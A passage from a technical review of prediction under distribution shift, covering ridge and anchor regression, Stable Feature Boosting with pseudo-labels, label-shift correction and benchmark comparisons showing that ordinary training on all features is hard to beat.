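E(Y − b·X − b·U)² = E(Y − b·X)² + λ‖b‖².

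The cross term vanishes because U is unrelated to everything else. The right-hand side is the ridge objective. If the error variance is at most λ for every feature, the worst case is a variance of λ for all of them, so ridge minimizes the worst-case risk over this set. If the errors can also be correlated, the worst-case penalty becomes λ times the square of the sum of absolute coefficients, which is similar to the lasso's penalty. Vankadara and colleagues cite similar results that equate worst-case risk with penalties on the size of the coefficients.

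Under this interpretation, λ is a shift budget that an analyst can take from the measuring instruments' specifications. Each feature can have its own budget, and the choice of units no longer matters because the error variance scales with the unit. If the training data already contain the same measurement errors, least squares has adjusted to them and needs no penalty.

Measurement error differs from the feature shifts that anchor regression covers. If a patient's true exposure changes by t, the outcome changes by a·t and the prediction by b·t, so the residual changes by (a − b)·t. If only the recorded exposure changes, the outcome does not change and the residual changes by −b·t. Protecting against real changes in the features therefore penalises the distance between b and the causal coefficients, as the closed form for bounded shifts does, while protecting against recording errors penalises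 the distance between b and zero. The two penalties are the same for a feature with no causal effect, such as the test in the illness example, where the penalty for a shift was sw², a ridge penalty on the test's coefficient alone.

The table shows both penalties applied to the one-feature example and to the same example with the confounder's sign reversed. Ridge with λ = 4 covers recording errors of variance 4. Anchor regression with γ = 5 covers real shifts whose square exceeds the training value of 1 by up to 4.

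| Rule | Coefficient if the confounder raises the outcome | Coefficient if it lowers the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 1 |
| Least squares | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Ridge, λ = 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Ridge, λ = 4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Ridge, λ → ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 0.71 |
| Anchor regression, γ → ∞ | 1 | 1 |

Anchor regression moves towards the causal coefficient from above or below because the anchor is a valid instrument here and its variation identifies that coefficient. Ridge uses only X and Y, and it reaches the causal coefficient only when the confounding has the right sign and λ is the right size. Even then, it loses as much accuracy on data like the training data as any other method that reaches that coefficient.

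## The case for keeping unstable features and relearning them without labels

Penalized methods such as anchor regression fix the weight on an unstable feature before the predictor reaches the target environment, so the analyst has to guess how far the feature's relationship with the outcome will shift. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, argue that an analyst can sometimes avoid the tradeoff by waiting for cases from the target environment. An unstable feature is often informative within each environment, and the analyst can relearn its relationship with the outcome from the new cases without labels, using predictions from the stable features in place of the outcomes.

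The illness example used a simple version of this idea, since we could tell from a batch of new patients how far the test had drifted. Eastwood and colleagues consider outcomes that fall into classes, such as ill or healthy, and features whose relationship to the outcome may change in any way, including reversing.

### Stable Feature Boosting

Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, works as follows:

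1. In the training environments, learn one set of stable features and one set of unstable ones. The objective includes a stability penalty, such as the one from invariant risk minimisation, and a penalty on any dependence between the two sets among cases with the same outcome. Then calibrate the stable predictor, so that about 75% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 75% do have the outcome.
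2. In the target setting, predict each new case from its stable features alone. These predictions serve as provisional outcomes, called pseudo-labels.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct this classifier for the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.
5. Combine the corrected classifier with the stable predictor.

Step 3 leaves out the stable features because the pseudo-labels came from them. A classifier with access to both kinds of features could fit the pseudo-labels best by ignoring the unstable ones.

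Eastwood and colleagues prove that the method works under three conditions. The stable features must have the same relationship with the outcome in the target setting as in training, and must carry some information about the outcome there. The third condition, complementarity, is that the stable and unstable features are independent among cases with the same outcome in the same environment. The illness example meets it, because exposure does not help predict the test reading once the severity is known.

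Write X_S and X_U for the stable and unstable features, Y for an outcome of 0 or 1, and Ŷ for the pseudo-label. Let ε₁ be the share of cases with outcome 1 whose pseudo-label is also 1, and ε₀ the same share for outcome 0. The correction in step 4 is

P(Y = 1 | X_U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Let q be the left-hand side of the formula. A pseudo-label of 1 is either right, with probability ε₁q, or wrong, with probability (1 − ε₀)(1 − q). Adding the two gives P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U), and solving for q gives the formula. The derivation relies on complementarity, which makes ε₀ and ε₁ the same for every value of X_U. The denominator is positive whenever the stable features are informative.

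The analyst can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ without labels. If the calibrated stable predictor gives a case probability p of having outcome 1, and the analyst randomly sets the case's pseudo-label to 1 with that same probability, the outcome and the pseudo-label are both 1 with probability p². So ε₁ is the average of p² divided by the average of p.

Step 5 adds up log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)):

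log-odds(Y | X_S, X_U) = log-odds(Y | X_S) + log-odds(Y | X_U) − log-odds(Y).

The last term corrects for double counting, because both predictions already include how common the outcome is. As the number of unlabelled cases grows, the combined predictor approaches the best possible one for the target setting, if the classifier in step 3 learns to predict the pseudo-labels.

Eastwood and colleagues also work out which causal structures satisfy the conditions. If there are no hidden confounders, an unstable feature that meets the conditions and adds information is always an effect of the outcome. The stable blanket discards these features.

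### An example with coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced a convenient test case that uses coloured digits. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green. Suppose the two classes are equally common and, in the target setting, green goes with "high" and red with "low" in 90% of images. The analyst doesn't know this, and the association may have been reversed in training.

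Take the class that the shape suggests as the pseudo-label. Of the green images, 90% are high, and three quarters of those get the pseudo-label "high". The other 10% are low, and a quarter of those get it too. The raw classifier therefore gives green images a probability of

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

of being high. The correction recovers the true figure:

(0.70 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.90.

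(Eastwood and colleagues draw the pseudo-labels at random, as described above. Their accuracy is then 0.625 and the raw figure is 0.60, but the corrected figure is again 0.90.)

For a green digit with a high shape, the shape gives odds of 3 to 1 and the colour 9 to 1, which combine to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. When shape and colour disagree, the odds are 9 to 3 in favour of the label the colour indicates, so predicting that label is right 75% of the time. Shape and colour agree in 70% of images, so using both gives an accuracy of 0.70 × 0.964 + 0.30 × 0.75, or 90%, compared with 75% for shape alone.

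Without the correction, accuracy would stay at 75%, because a probability of 0.70 means odds of only 2.3 to 1, and the prediction would follow shape whenever shape and colour disagreed. If the colours were reversed, the corrected figure would be 0.10 and accuracy would again be 90%. If colour were unrelated to the label, the corrected figure would be 0.50 and the prediction would depend on shape alone. The analyst never has to state a shift budget.

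But the correction magnifies sampling error, because it divides by ε₀ + ε₁ − 1, which is 0.5 here. With 100 green images, the standard error of the relearned 0.90 is about 0.09, compared with 0.03 if those images were labelled. Matching that precision without labels would take about nine times as many images. If the shape were right only 55% of the time, it would take about 275 times as many. The theorem covers stable features this weak, but they would be useful only with a very large batch.

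### Results on synthetic and real data

The table shows accuracy in the target setting, in percent. The invariant predictor uses invariant risk minimisation.

| Data | Ordinary predictor | Invariant predictor | Stable Feature Boosting before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, conditions hold | 9.9 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 89.2 |
| Synthetic, inputs not complementary | 11.6 | 69.6 | 74.9 | 88.6 |
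| Coloured digits | 27.9 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 88.1 |
| Photographs | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Art | 79.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| Cartoons | 74.3 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 76.6 |
| Sketches | 65.4 | 65.6 | 69.7 | 71.8 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 90.3 |

The two synthetic datasets and the coloured digits favour relearning, because the unstable feature's relationship to the label is roughly reversed in the target setting and the best possible accuracy is about 90%. For the digits, Eastwood and colleagues also followed the usual practice of choosing each method's training settings using labelled target images, which a real user would not have.

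The photographs, art, cartoons and sketches come from one dataset with seven kinds of object, and each row shows a predictor trained on the other three styles. Nobody designed these shifts to suit the method, and there is no particular reason to think complementarity holds, but relearning still added 2.1 to 2.9 points. ACTIR, an earlier method that assumes the outcome causes the features, did better on art (82.5%) and equally well on cartoons. On the tissue images, where the task is to detect tumours, enforcing stability did no better than ordinary training, and relearning added only half a point.

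Pseudo-labels are common in test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model using unlabelled data from the setting where it is used. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the most direct approach takes them from the model's own predictions, while others use similar cases or a separate pretrained model. Eastwood and colleagues tried the direct approach on the digits. When the colours were completely reversed, retraining an ordinary predictor on its own predictions reduced its accuracy from 7.6% to zero, because it started with the old meaning of the colours and retraining reinforced it.

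Starting from an invariant predictor worked much better. With the colours reversed in 90% of images, plain retraining raised accuracy from 69.6% to 87.2%, close to the 88.7% of Stable Feature Boosting. But when colour carried no information, plain retraining lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 63.5%, while Stable Feature Boosting scored 69.2%. So most of the gain under a large reversal came from the stable starting point, and the rest of Stable Feature Boosting mainly prevented a loss of accuracy when colour was uninformative.

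Retraining can still work in that case. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* proves that, if the initial classifier is reasonably accurate, a related procedure stops using a feature that has become uninformative in the target setting. The proof covers linear classifiers and particular distributions of the features.

### When the features share more than the outcome

Complementarity is the condition most likely to fail without warning. Eastwood and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as a disease affecting half of exposed patients and no one else. Half of all patients are exposed, and half carry a genetic marker, independently of exposure. In one version, the exposed patients who fall ill are those with the marker, and in the other they are those without it. Exposure predicts illness equally well in both versions, and the unlabelled data are identical,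 so no method could learn from those data which version holds. Stable Feature Boosting would treat the marker as uninformative, which does no harm but misses that exposure and the marker together predict illness perfectly.

Relearning can also reduce accuracy, as a variant of the digit example made for this text shows. Suppose the colour depends on the digit's shape instead of its label, and matches the class that the shape suggests in 70% of images. Colour then adds no information about the label beyond what shape provides. But shape and colour still agree in 70% of images, as before, so the unlabelled data are the same and the method again estimates a probability of 0.90 that green means "high". It therefore uses the colour whenever the two disagree, and accuracy falls from 75% to 60%.

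Labelled training data can reveal this kind of dependence if it already exists there, but not if it first arises in the target setting. For instance, a hospital might start ordering a more sensitive test for patients with a known exposure.

One of the synthetic datasets in the table violates complementarity, yet relearning raised accuracy by nearly 14 points. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may be weak in the target setting, or that some weaker condition is enough. Another possible explanation is that the method, which learns its features from both inputs together, found a complementary feature even though the raw inputs are not complementary. Under the dataset's equations, comparing the two inputs yields a noisy copy of the outcome, and the noise is independent of the stable input.

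### Changed proportions of outcomes

Stable Feature Boosting assumes that the stable features predict the outcome equally well everywhere. That assumption fails if a disease becomes more common for reasons the features do not record. A simple case is label shift, in which the proportions of ill and healthy patients change but the distribution of features within each group stays the same.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and that half of the training patients were ill. At a new hospital, it flags 26% of patients. If a share π of them is ill, then 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.26, so π is 0.20. This applies the earlier correction formula to the whole hospital. The probability that a flagged patient is ill falls from 90% in training (odds of 9 to 1) to 69% at the new hospital (odds of 9 to 4). With more than two outcomes, the analyst solves a system of equations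 of the same kind, using a matrix of the classifier's error rates.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names this approach and maximum likelihood as the two leading ones, and notes that maximum likelihood assumes a reasonably accurate classifier, a point that later work rarely mentions. Even with a good classifier, the estimate is imprecise when there are few cases. With 100 new patients, the standard error of the estimated 20% is 5.5 points. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) built prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. With 100 labelled training cases and 100 unlabelled target cases, sets that ignored the uncertainty in the estimate included the right answer clearly less often than that. Their remedy is to account for every combination of proportions consistent with the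 data, which keeps the guarantee but makes the lists longer.

Some changes do not show up in the estimates. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a target dataset whose annotation standard had no label for one of the classes. The procedures tested in the paper did not detect the missing class, so the analyst had to learn of it from the dataset's documentation.

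Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, extend label shift to unstable features. They treat the outcome and a nuisance factor, such as a patient's sex, as a combined label, and assume that only the proportions of the combinations change. Starting from the training proportions, they compute how probable each combination is for every new case, average these probabilities to get new proportions, and repeat until the proportions stop changing. They then make predictions using the final proportions instead of the training ones.

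They tested this on chest X-rays, training predictors to detect fluid around the lungs on data in which sex and the diagnosis were strongly correlated. As the correlation changed, the ordinary predictor got steadily worse, while the invariant ones stayed level. The adapted predictor did better than the invariant ones except where sex and diagnosis were unrelated, so adapting to the correlation could not help.

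On standard benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy from 93.2% with ordinary training to 95.2% for birds against land and water backgrounds, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.0% for online comments. Accuracy on the comments fell because the most common combination in training was even more common in the test data, which favoured the ordinary predictor. Unlike Stable Feature Boosting, the method also needs training data that record the nuisance factor.

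If the factor is a hidden confounder, recorded proxies can sometimes replace it. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that proxies can identify the best target predictor without target labels, given either several training environments or a recorded variable that mediates the direct link between the features and the outcome. When the proxies are too coarse to distinguish every value of the confounder, *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) groups the values that look alike.

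### When the outcome's own mechanism changes

Label shift moves the proportions for everyone at once. The outcome's mechanism can also change in a more complicated way, so that a disease becomes more common among the old and rarer among the young. This breaks the central assumption of full invariance. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, show that an analyst can still recover the new relationship if some part of it stays fixed. They look for features x for which the probability of outcome y in environment e has the form

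P(Y = y | x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x)).

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so a model can learn it from labelled training data. The function ψ_e may change, but it does not involve the outcome, so unlabelled target data are enough to estimate it. Goddard and Xiang call this environment-label separation.

Their main example uses an effect of the outcome whose mechanism does not change. Let x be a patient's age, and let the effect be a blood marker that averages g₁(x) in ill patients of that age and g₂(x) in healthy ones. If a share p(x) of the new patients of age x is ill, their overall average m(x) satisfies

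m(x) = g₁(x)p(x) + g₂(x)(1 − p(x)).

The two shares also add up to 1. In matrix form, these two equations say that (m(x), 1) equals a matrix V(x) times (p(x), 1 − p(x)), where the rows of V(x) are (g₁(x), g₂(x)) and (1, 1). Inverting the matrix gives

p(x) = (m(x) − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x)).

Suppose the marker averages 8 in ill 60-year-olds and 2 in healthy ones. If 60-year-olds at the new hospital average 5, half of them are ill, even if only a fifth were ill in training. This estimate still holds if a hidden confounder affects the illness, as long as it does not also affect the marker. The matrix has no inverse if the marker has the same average in ill and healthy patients, and distinguishing L outcomes generally requires L − 1 effects of the outcome on the markers.

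When the analyst does not know which features play these roles, Goddard and Xiang's algorithm searches over combinations of features. It favours combinations with low estimated risk in the target setting and penalises those for which the marker's mechanism appears to differ between training environments. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so when there are many features, only some combinations can be searched.

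In simulations with two outcomes, where the causes had very different effects in the target setting, the method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for a neural network and 50% for stabilized regression. Goddard and Xiang also used a light tunnel like the one Kühne and colleagues used. The task was to predict whether the green light was low, medium or high, and each of the three environments restricted its brightness to a different range. They trained on each pair of environments and tested on the third. The version of the method with neural networks was the most accurate each time. An ordinary neural network and logistic regression reached at most about 50% when the test range was low or high, and about 25% when it was medium.

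None of the rival methods in these tests used the unlabelled target data. The results therefore show that adapting helped, but not that this method beats a label-shift correction. The method also requires the marker's mechanism to stay exactly the same. If the new laboratory's readings are 0.6 too high, the estimated share of ill 60-year-olds rises from 50% to 60%.

### Telling a drifting test from sicker patients

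Stable Feature Boosting would attribute the rise in test readings from that laboratory error to the test, because it assumes that the outcome's relationship with its causes is stable. Goddard and Xiang instead assume that the test is stable, so they attribute the rise to the patients. Unlabelled data often fit both explanations.

In the illness example, suppose that X2 − X1 averages 2 among the new patients instead of 0. Either the test reads 2 points too high, or the patients are 2 points more ill than their exposure explains. Adjusting for the right explanation gives a risk of 0.5, while adjusting for the wrong one gives 4.5 in either case. The unadjusted ordinary predictor has a risk of 1.5, so relearning can be worse than doing nothing. More unlabelled patients would not help. The analyst needs other evidence of which mechanism changed, such as the laboratory's reading of a sample with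 a known value.

### Waiting for a batch

Every method in this section needs a batch of cases from the target setting before its adjusted predictions are reliable. The size of the batch depends on how much there is to relearn. If only the average of the test has drifted, the relearned predictor has a risk of 1/2 + 1/(2n) after n patients, or 0.55 after ten. This is lower than the 0.625 risk of the predictor designed for a shift budget of 2 when nothing shifts. Sun and colleagues adapted with 64 or 512 images, and the larger batch gave results closer to those they got by supplying the true proportions. Goddard and Xiang drew 750 cases from each environment.

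Until the batch arrives, the first patients still need a predictor, and the options are the same as before: discard, shrink or keep the unstable features. A batch can also go out of date. If the laboratory recalibrates its instruments after the tenth patient, the adjusted predictor subtracts an error that no longer exists.

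## The case for ordinary training on all features

Discarding an unstable feature lowers accuracy, shrinking its weight requires a guess about the next shift, and relearning its role requires a batch of new cases. Ordinary training on all features avoids these problems, and no other rule does better on average if the training data cover a very large number of hospitals and the new hospital is a random draw from the same population. The average error over the training hospitals is then almost the same as the expected error at the new one, so minimising the first also minimises the second. Ordinary training already shrinks the weights of unstable features, and any further penalty would raise the expected error. In the illness example, pooled least squares gives the test a weight of 1/(2 + V), which is small if the test's calibration varies a lot between hospitals.

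Real datasets cover few environments, and new ones are not drawn at random, so only experiments can show whether ordinary training still does well. Such experiments belong to domain generalization, the study of predictors for environments absent from the training data.

### Comparisons on new environments

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) because earlier papers had used different networks and tuning methods. They trained 58,000 image classifiers on seven datasets, using ordinary training and 13 rival methods. In each run they held out one environment, such as the sketches in a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and measured accuracy on it. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times.

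Someone then has to pick one of the 20 without any cases from the target setting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried two realistic ways of doing this and an unrealistic one that uses labelled target images. The table gives percentage accuracy for ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and CORAL, the method with the highest average accuracy, which makes the features' covariances similar across environments.

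| Data for choosing the settings | Ordinary, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | CORAL, all datasets | Ordinary, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Labelled cases from the target environment | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

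Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. The second row of their results is an exception, with CORAL ahead by 1.8 points, though they found none of the improvements statistically significant. Some of the near-ties also arise because many of the rival methods have a penalty that the analyst can set to zero, which turns them into ordinary training.

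On the coloured digits, IRM has a clear lead only when it is tuned using target labels. Held-out cases from the training environments have the same misleading colours as the training data, so tuning on them favours the settings that rely most on colour. An analyst who needs a stability penalty may therefore have no way to tell how strong to make it.

Nastl and Hardt's 2024 paper *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* moved the question from images to tables of personal data, where one can ask whether each column causes the outcome. For each of 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and voting, they used published research to pick a strict set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome, and a wider set of "arguably causal" ones. For diabetes, the strict set had 4 of the 25 features, including education and former smoking. The wider set had 17,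 adding features such as obesity, which can lead to diabetes but can also follow from its treatment.

In all 16 tasks, predictors with every feature had the highest accuracy both in the training environments and in the new one, up to statistical error. The wider causal set came second and the strict set last. More surprisingly, the causal predictors were not steadier either. In seven tasks, moving to the new environment reduced accuracy significantly less with all features than with the strict set. The strict set had a smaller drop in only one task, hospital mortality, where its predictor predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

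Nastl and Hardt also ran IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments, and none improved on ordinary training with the arguably causal features. To check for mistakes in how they had sorted features by causal status, they removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

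Later comparisons are less one-sided. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still describes ordinary training as hard to beat, citing similar results on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real shifts. It also cites a 2022 comparison on ten datasets in which methods that used unlabelled target data often failed to improve on strong ordinary predictors, which is a warning for anyone who plans to relearn unstable features. In the most recent large comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They call the gains from eight specialised methods marginal, but in their tables the best method led ordinary training by 4 to 6 points at recognising kitchen activities, 8 at diagnosing motor faults and 1 at judging sentiment.

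The best method differed from task to task, and choosing it after seeing the results overstates what an analyst could have gained. Still, three of the eight methods beat ordinary training on all ten average accuracies that Dong and colleagues report for these tasks with several training environments. Only one of the three, JAT, works mainly by removing information about the environment, and its lead ranged from 0.5 to 4.1 points. MOOSA, which had the largest lead on motor faults, trains the network on extra problems, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. Some methods now beat ordinary training, but much of the improvement comes from learning better features rather than from discarding unstable ones.

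*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for images. Methods that average several networks, or several stages of one network's training, beat ordinary training by a large margin, while invariance penalties do not do so consistently.

### Shifts below the break-even point

Nastl and Hardt doubt that the assumptions behind causal predictors hold in data like theirs, though they do not dispute the theory itself. One of those assumptions is that shifts can be very large. In the illness example, discarding the test helps only when the squared shift exceeds 2. If most real shifts are smaller, the ordinary predictor will do better in most comparisons even though the test is unstable.

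Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with a simulation in which

Y = ax + s(b·r) + noise.

The causal feature is x, the non-causal features are listed in r, and s is the strength of the relationship between the non-causal features and the outcome. In the training data, s = 1. The predictor that used all features did better when s was also 1 in the test data, and the predictor that used only x did better when s was −1.

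Suppose the unstable feature r contributes s·b·r to the outcome, with s = 1 in training. Let the noise have variance 1, let r be independent of x with mean zero, and let B be the variance of b·r. The ordinary predictor is fitted to s = 1, so its risk is 1 + (1 − s)²B. The causal predictor leaves out r, so its risk is 1 + s²B. The two risks are equal at s = 1/2, whatever B is. Leaving out r therefore lowers risk only when the unstable relationship loses more than half its strength, and ordinary training will do better on any benchmark where the relationship weakens by a fifth or a third.

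Experiments with artificial shifts are consistent with the case for ordinary training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that specialised methods had a significant advantage over ordinary training only when a misleading correlation in the training data was extreme. In that case, the ordinary predictor relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance once it flipped. Even then, the specialised methods did much worse than an ideal predictor that ignored the correlation would have.

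Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason why ordinary training may suit tabular data. If environments differ only in how common each combination of feature values is, the best predictor is the same in all of them. The analyst should then use all the features to approximate that predictor as closely as possible.

### When the recorded causes are incomplete

The guarantee for a causal predictor holds only if it includes all the direct causes, or at least if the missing ones do not shift. Nastl and Hardt's strict sets of causal features were small. The set for predicting death in hospital had 5 of the 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal predictors did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

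Missing causes can reduce a predictor's stability as well as its accuracy. If an unrecorded cause becomes more common in the target setting, the recorded causes do not reflect the change, but an effect of the outcome does. In that case, as in the illness example, using more features makes the predictor more accurate and more stable.

Machlanski and colleagues examined how much each feature's relationship with the outcome had changed in the three of Nastl and Hardt's tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full predictors. Many of the features labelled causal, including birthplace and race for predicting income, had shifted most, while many of the others had barely shifted. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden confounders were present, so the study shows that the assumptions failed and does not test what happens when they hold.

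This is a fair reading of the theory, but a guarantee for the true causes has limited practical value if careful experts cannot find a set of causes that stays stable. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner to choose their features, and few analysts will do much better.

The results are weaker evidence against methods that look for stable features instead of causal ones. In all five tasks with features that were probably effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causal ones raised accuracy in the new environment. The stable blanket of Pfister and colleagues would also include such effects if their mechanisms did not shift. A comparison between the causal features alone and all features does not test this middle option.

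### Too few environments to find what is stable

An analyst who uses data to decide which relationships are stable needs enough environments to distinguish them from coincidences. Suppose two tests average 3 and 1 among ill patients at one hospital, and 1 and 3 at another. Among healthy patients the averages are the negatives of these, and every reading has independent noise of variance 1. Each test is unstable on its own, but their sum averages 4 in ill patients and −4 in healthy ones at both hospitals, so it would pass any check for stability on these data. If both tests average −1 in ill patients at a third hospital, a rule based on the sum would label most of those patients healthy.

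If the training data had included a hospital where both tests average 1 in ill patients, the sum and every other combination of the tests would have failed the check. With weights a and b on the tests, stability requires 3a + b = a + 3b = a + b, and only a = b = 0 satisfies this. Each environment after the first adds one such equation. Since d unstable features have d weights, some nonzero combination generally passes unless there are more than d environments.

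In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that invariant risk minimisation can fail when there are too few training environments. In their linear model, if environments outnumber unstable features, every solution that meets the method's requirement uses only stable features, under mild conditions. Otherwise, there is generally a solution that uses unstable features, meets the requirement exactly and has a lower training risk than the truly invariant predictor. Minimising training risk under the requirement therefore favours that solution over the invariant one, and more cases from the same environments do not help. For nonlinear predictors, they found that a predictor can come extremely close to meeting the requirement in training and still behave like an ordinary predictor in settings that differ enough from the training environments.

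The dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches provides three training environments at a time, which is enough for at most two unstable features, but the network that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used turns each image into about two thousand numbers. Methods that test each feature for stability also have trouble. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found causes in only one.

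A penalty that makes the environments look alike can also remove stable information. Vuong and colleagues note that a predictor cannot work everywhere unless its internal features keep everything the inputs reveal about the stable causes. With few environments, the penalty may discard some of this information, and nothing in the training data would show the loss. They suggest that averaging networks helps because it preserves more of it. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the strength of such a penalty on one split of the same four-style dataset. Accuracy in the target style peaked at a weak penalty of 0.01 and collapsed when the penalty was too strong. This counts against full invariance, although the best penalty was not zero.

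### More varied data in place of a penalty

If there are too few environments, one option is to collect more and train in the ordinary way. A feature that predicts unreliably across the training environments then gets a low weight without anyone specifying a shift budget. Better general-purpose features also help. In the DomainBed experiments, replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ordinary training's accuracy in new environments by 3.7 points, several times any competing method's advantage over ordinary training under the usual tuning.

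For tables, the variety of relationships in the data seems to matter more than the volume. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models trained on many prediction tasks so that they can make predictions on tables they have never seen. The study kept the number of rows and columns fixed and varied the number of tasks by changing which column the model had to predict and which ones it could use. As the number of tasks rose from five to tens of thousands, performance on other datasets went from barely better than guessing to good. But this variety came from changing the prediction task, so the result does not show that the models predict well when an unstable feature changes its meaning between training and use.

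Very large datasets also make it hard to tell whether a target setting is new. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that datasets of web images cover so many styles that they may already include the test environment. A model that does well on sketches may have trained on many of them. That works for someone who only wants to classify sketches, but the model's accuracy on them provides no evidence about shifts that the web does not contain.

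### Tests in which robustness cannot pay

Defenders of invariance reply that the benchmarks are flawed. When researchers plot many models' accuracy in the training environments against their accuracy in a new one, the points often lie close to a rising line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Many have taken this pattern as a sign that harmful unstable features are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks showing this pattern cannot measure robustness to such features.

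In the coloured digits example, suppose shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy everywhere, and colour predicts it with 90% accuracy in training. A model that switches from shape to colour raises its training accuracy from 75% to 90%. If colour is still right 80% of the time in the test images, the switch also raises test accuracy, from 75% to 80%. On a plot of test accuracy against training accuracy, the two models then lie on a rising line, and the one that ignores colour has the lower test accuracy. If colour is right only 10% of the time, the switch lowers test accuracy to 10% and the line slopes down. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) shows that, in general, the line slopes down only if the unstable correlation reverses or becomes sufficiently weak in the test data, which in this example means that colour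 is right less than 75% of the time.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them, including many from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). They recommend building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

The argument explains why robust methods do not outperform ordinary training on these datasets, but it does not settle whether an analyst should use one. Some of the environments are real, and if accuracy on the line is common in them, that is some evidence that ordinary training handles common shifts. Keeping only the tests in which a correlation breaks down would show which method does best after a breakdown. Neither kind of benchmark estimates how often breakdowns happen, because researchers chose the datasets for convenience or difficulty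 rather than sampling them from the settings in which people use predictors.

### Averages and rare failures

Even within one test environment, a model's good average score can hide a group of cases where using an unstable feature does harm. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. Such a model can score well overall but miss untreated patients, who don't yet have a tube.

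In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of this kind. They found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher training-environment accuracy did worse. A search for a pattern will tend to find it, and some images are just hard or mislabelled. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that the researchers separated out the most frequently misclassified examples for this reason. The subsets show that training-environment accuracy can correlate positively with accuracy on the whole test set but negatively with accuracy on a large part of it. They don't show that a real target setting would consist mainly of such cases.

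An average over environments can hide a poor result in one of them. In the motor-fault data of Dong and colleagues, ordinary training averaged 70% over four operating conditions, but it scored 42% in one and between 76% and 84% in the others. A network trained on the difficult condition reached almost 100%. MOOSA, the method with the highest average, scored only 51% in that condition.

The comparisons establish that ordinary training on all features is a strong default for average accuracy when the new environment resembles those in the benchmarks, and that using only the known causes is usually a poor choice there. They provide much less evidence about rare, large shifts. Even if Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks were a random sample, finding no exceptions among them would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with exceptions in up to 17% of tasks. Accuracy can also understate how bad a failure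 is, because each wrong answer counts as one error however far off the prediction was.

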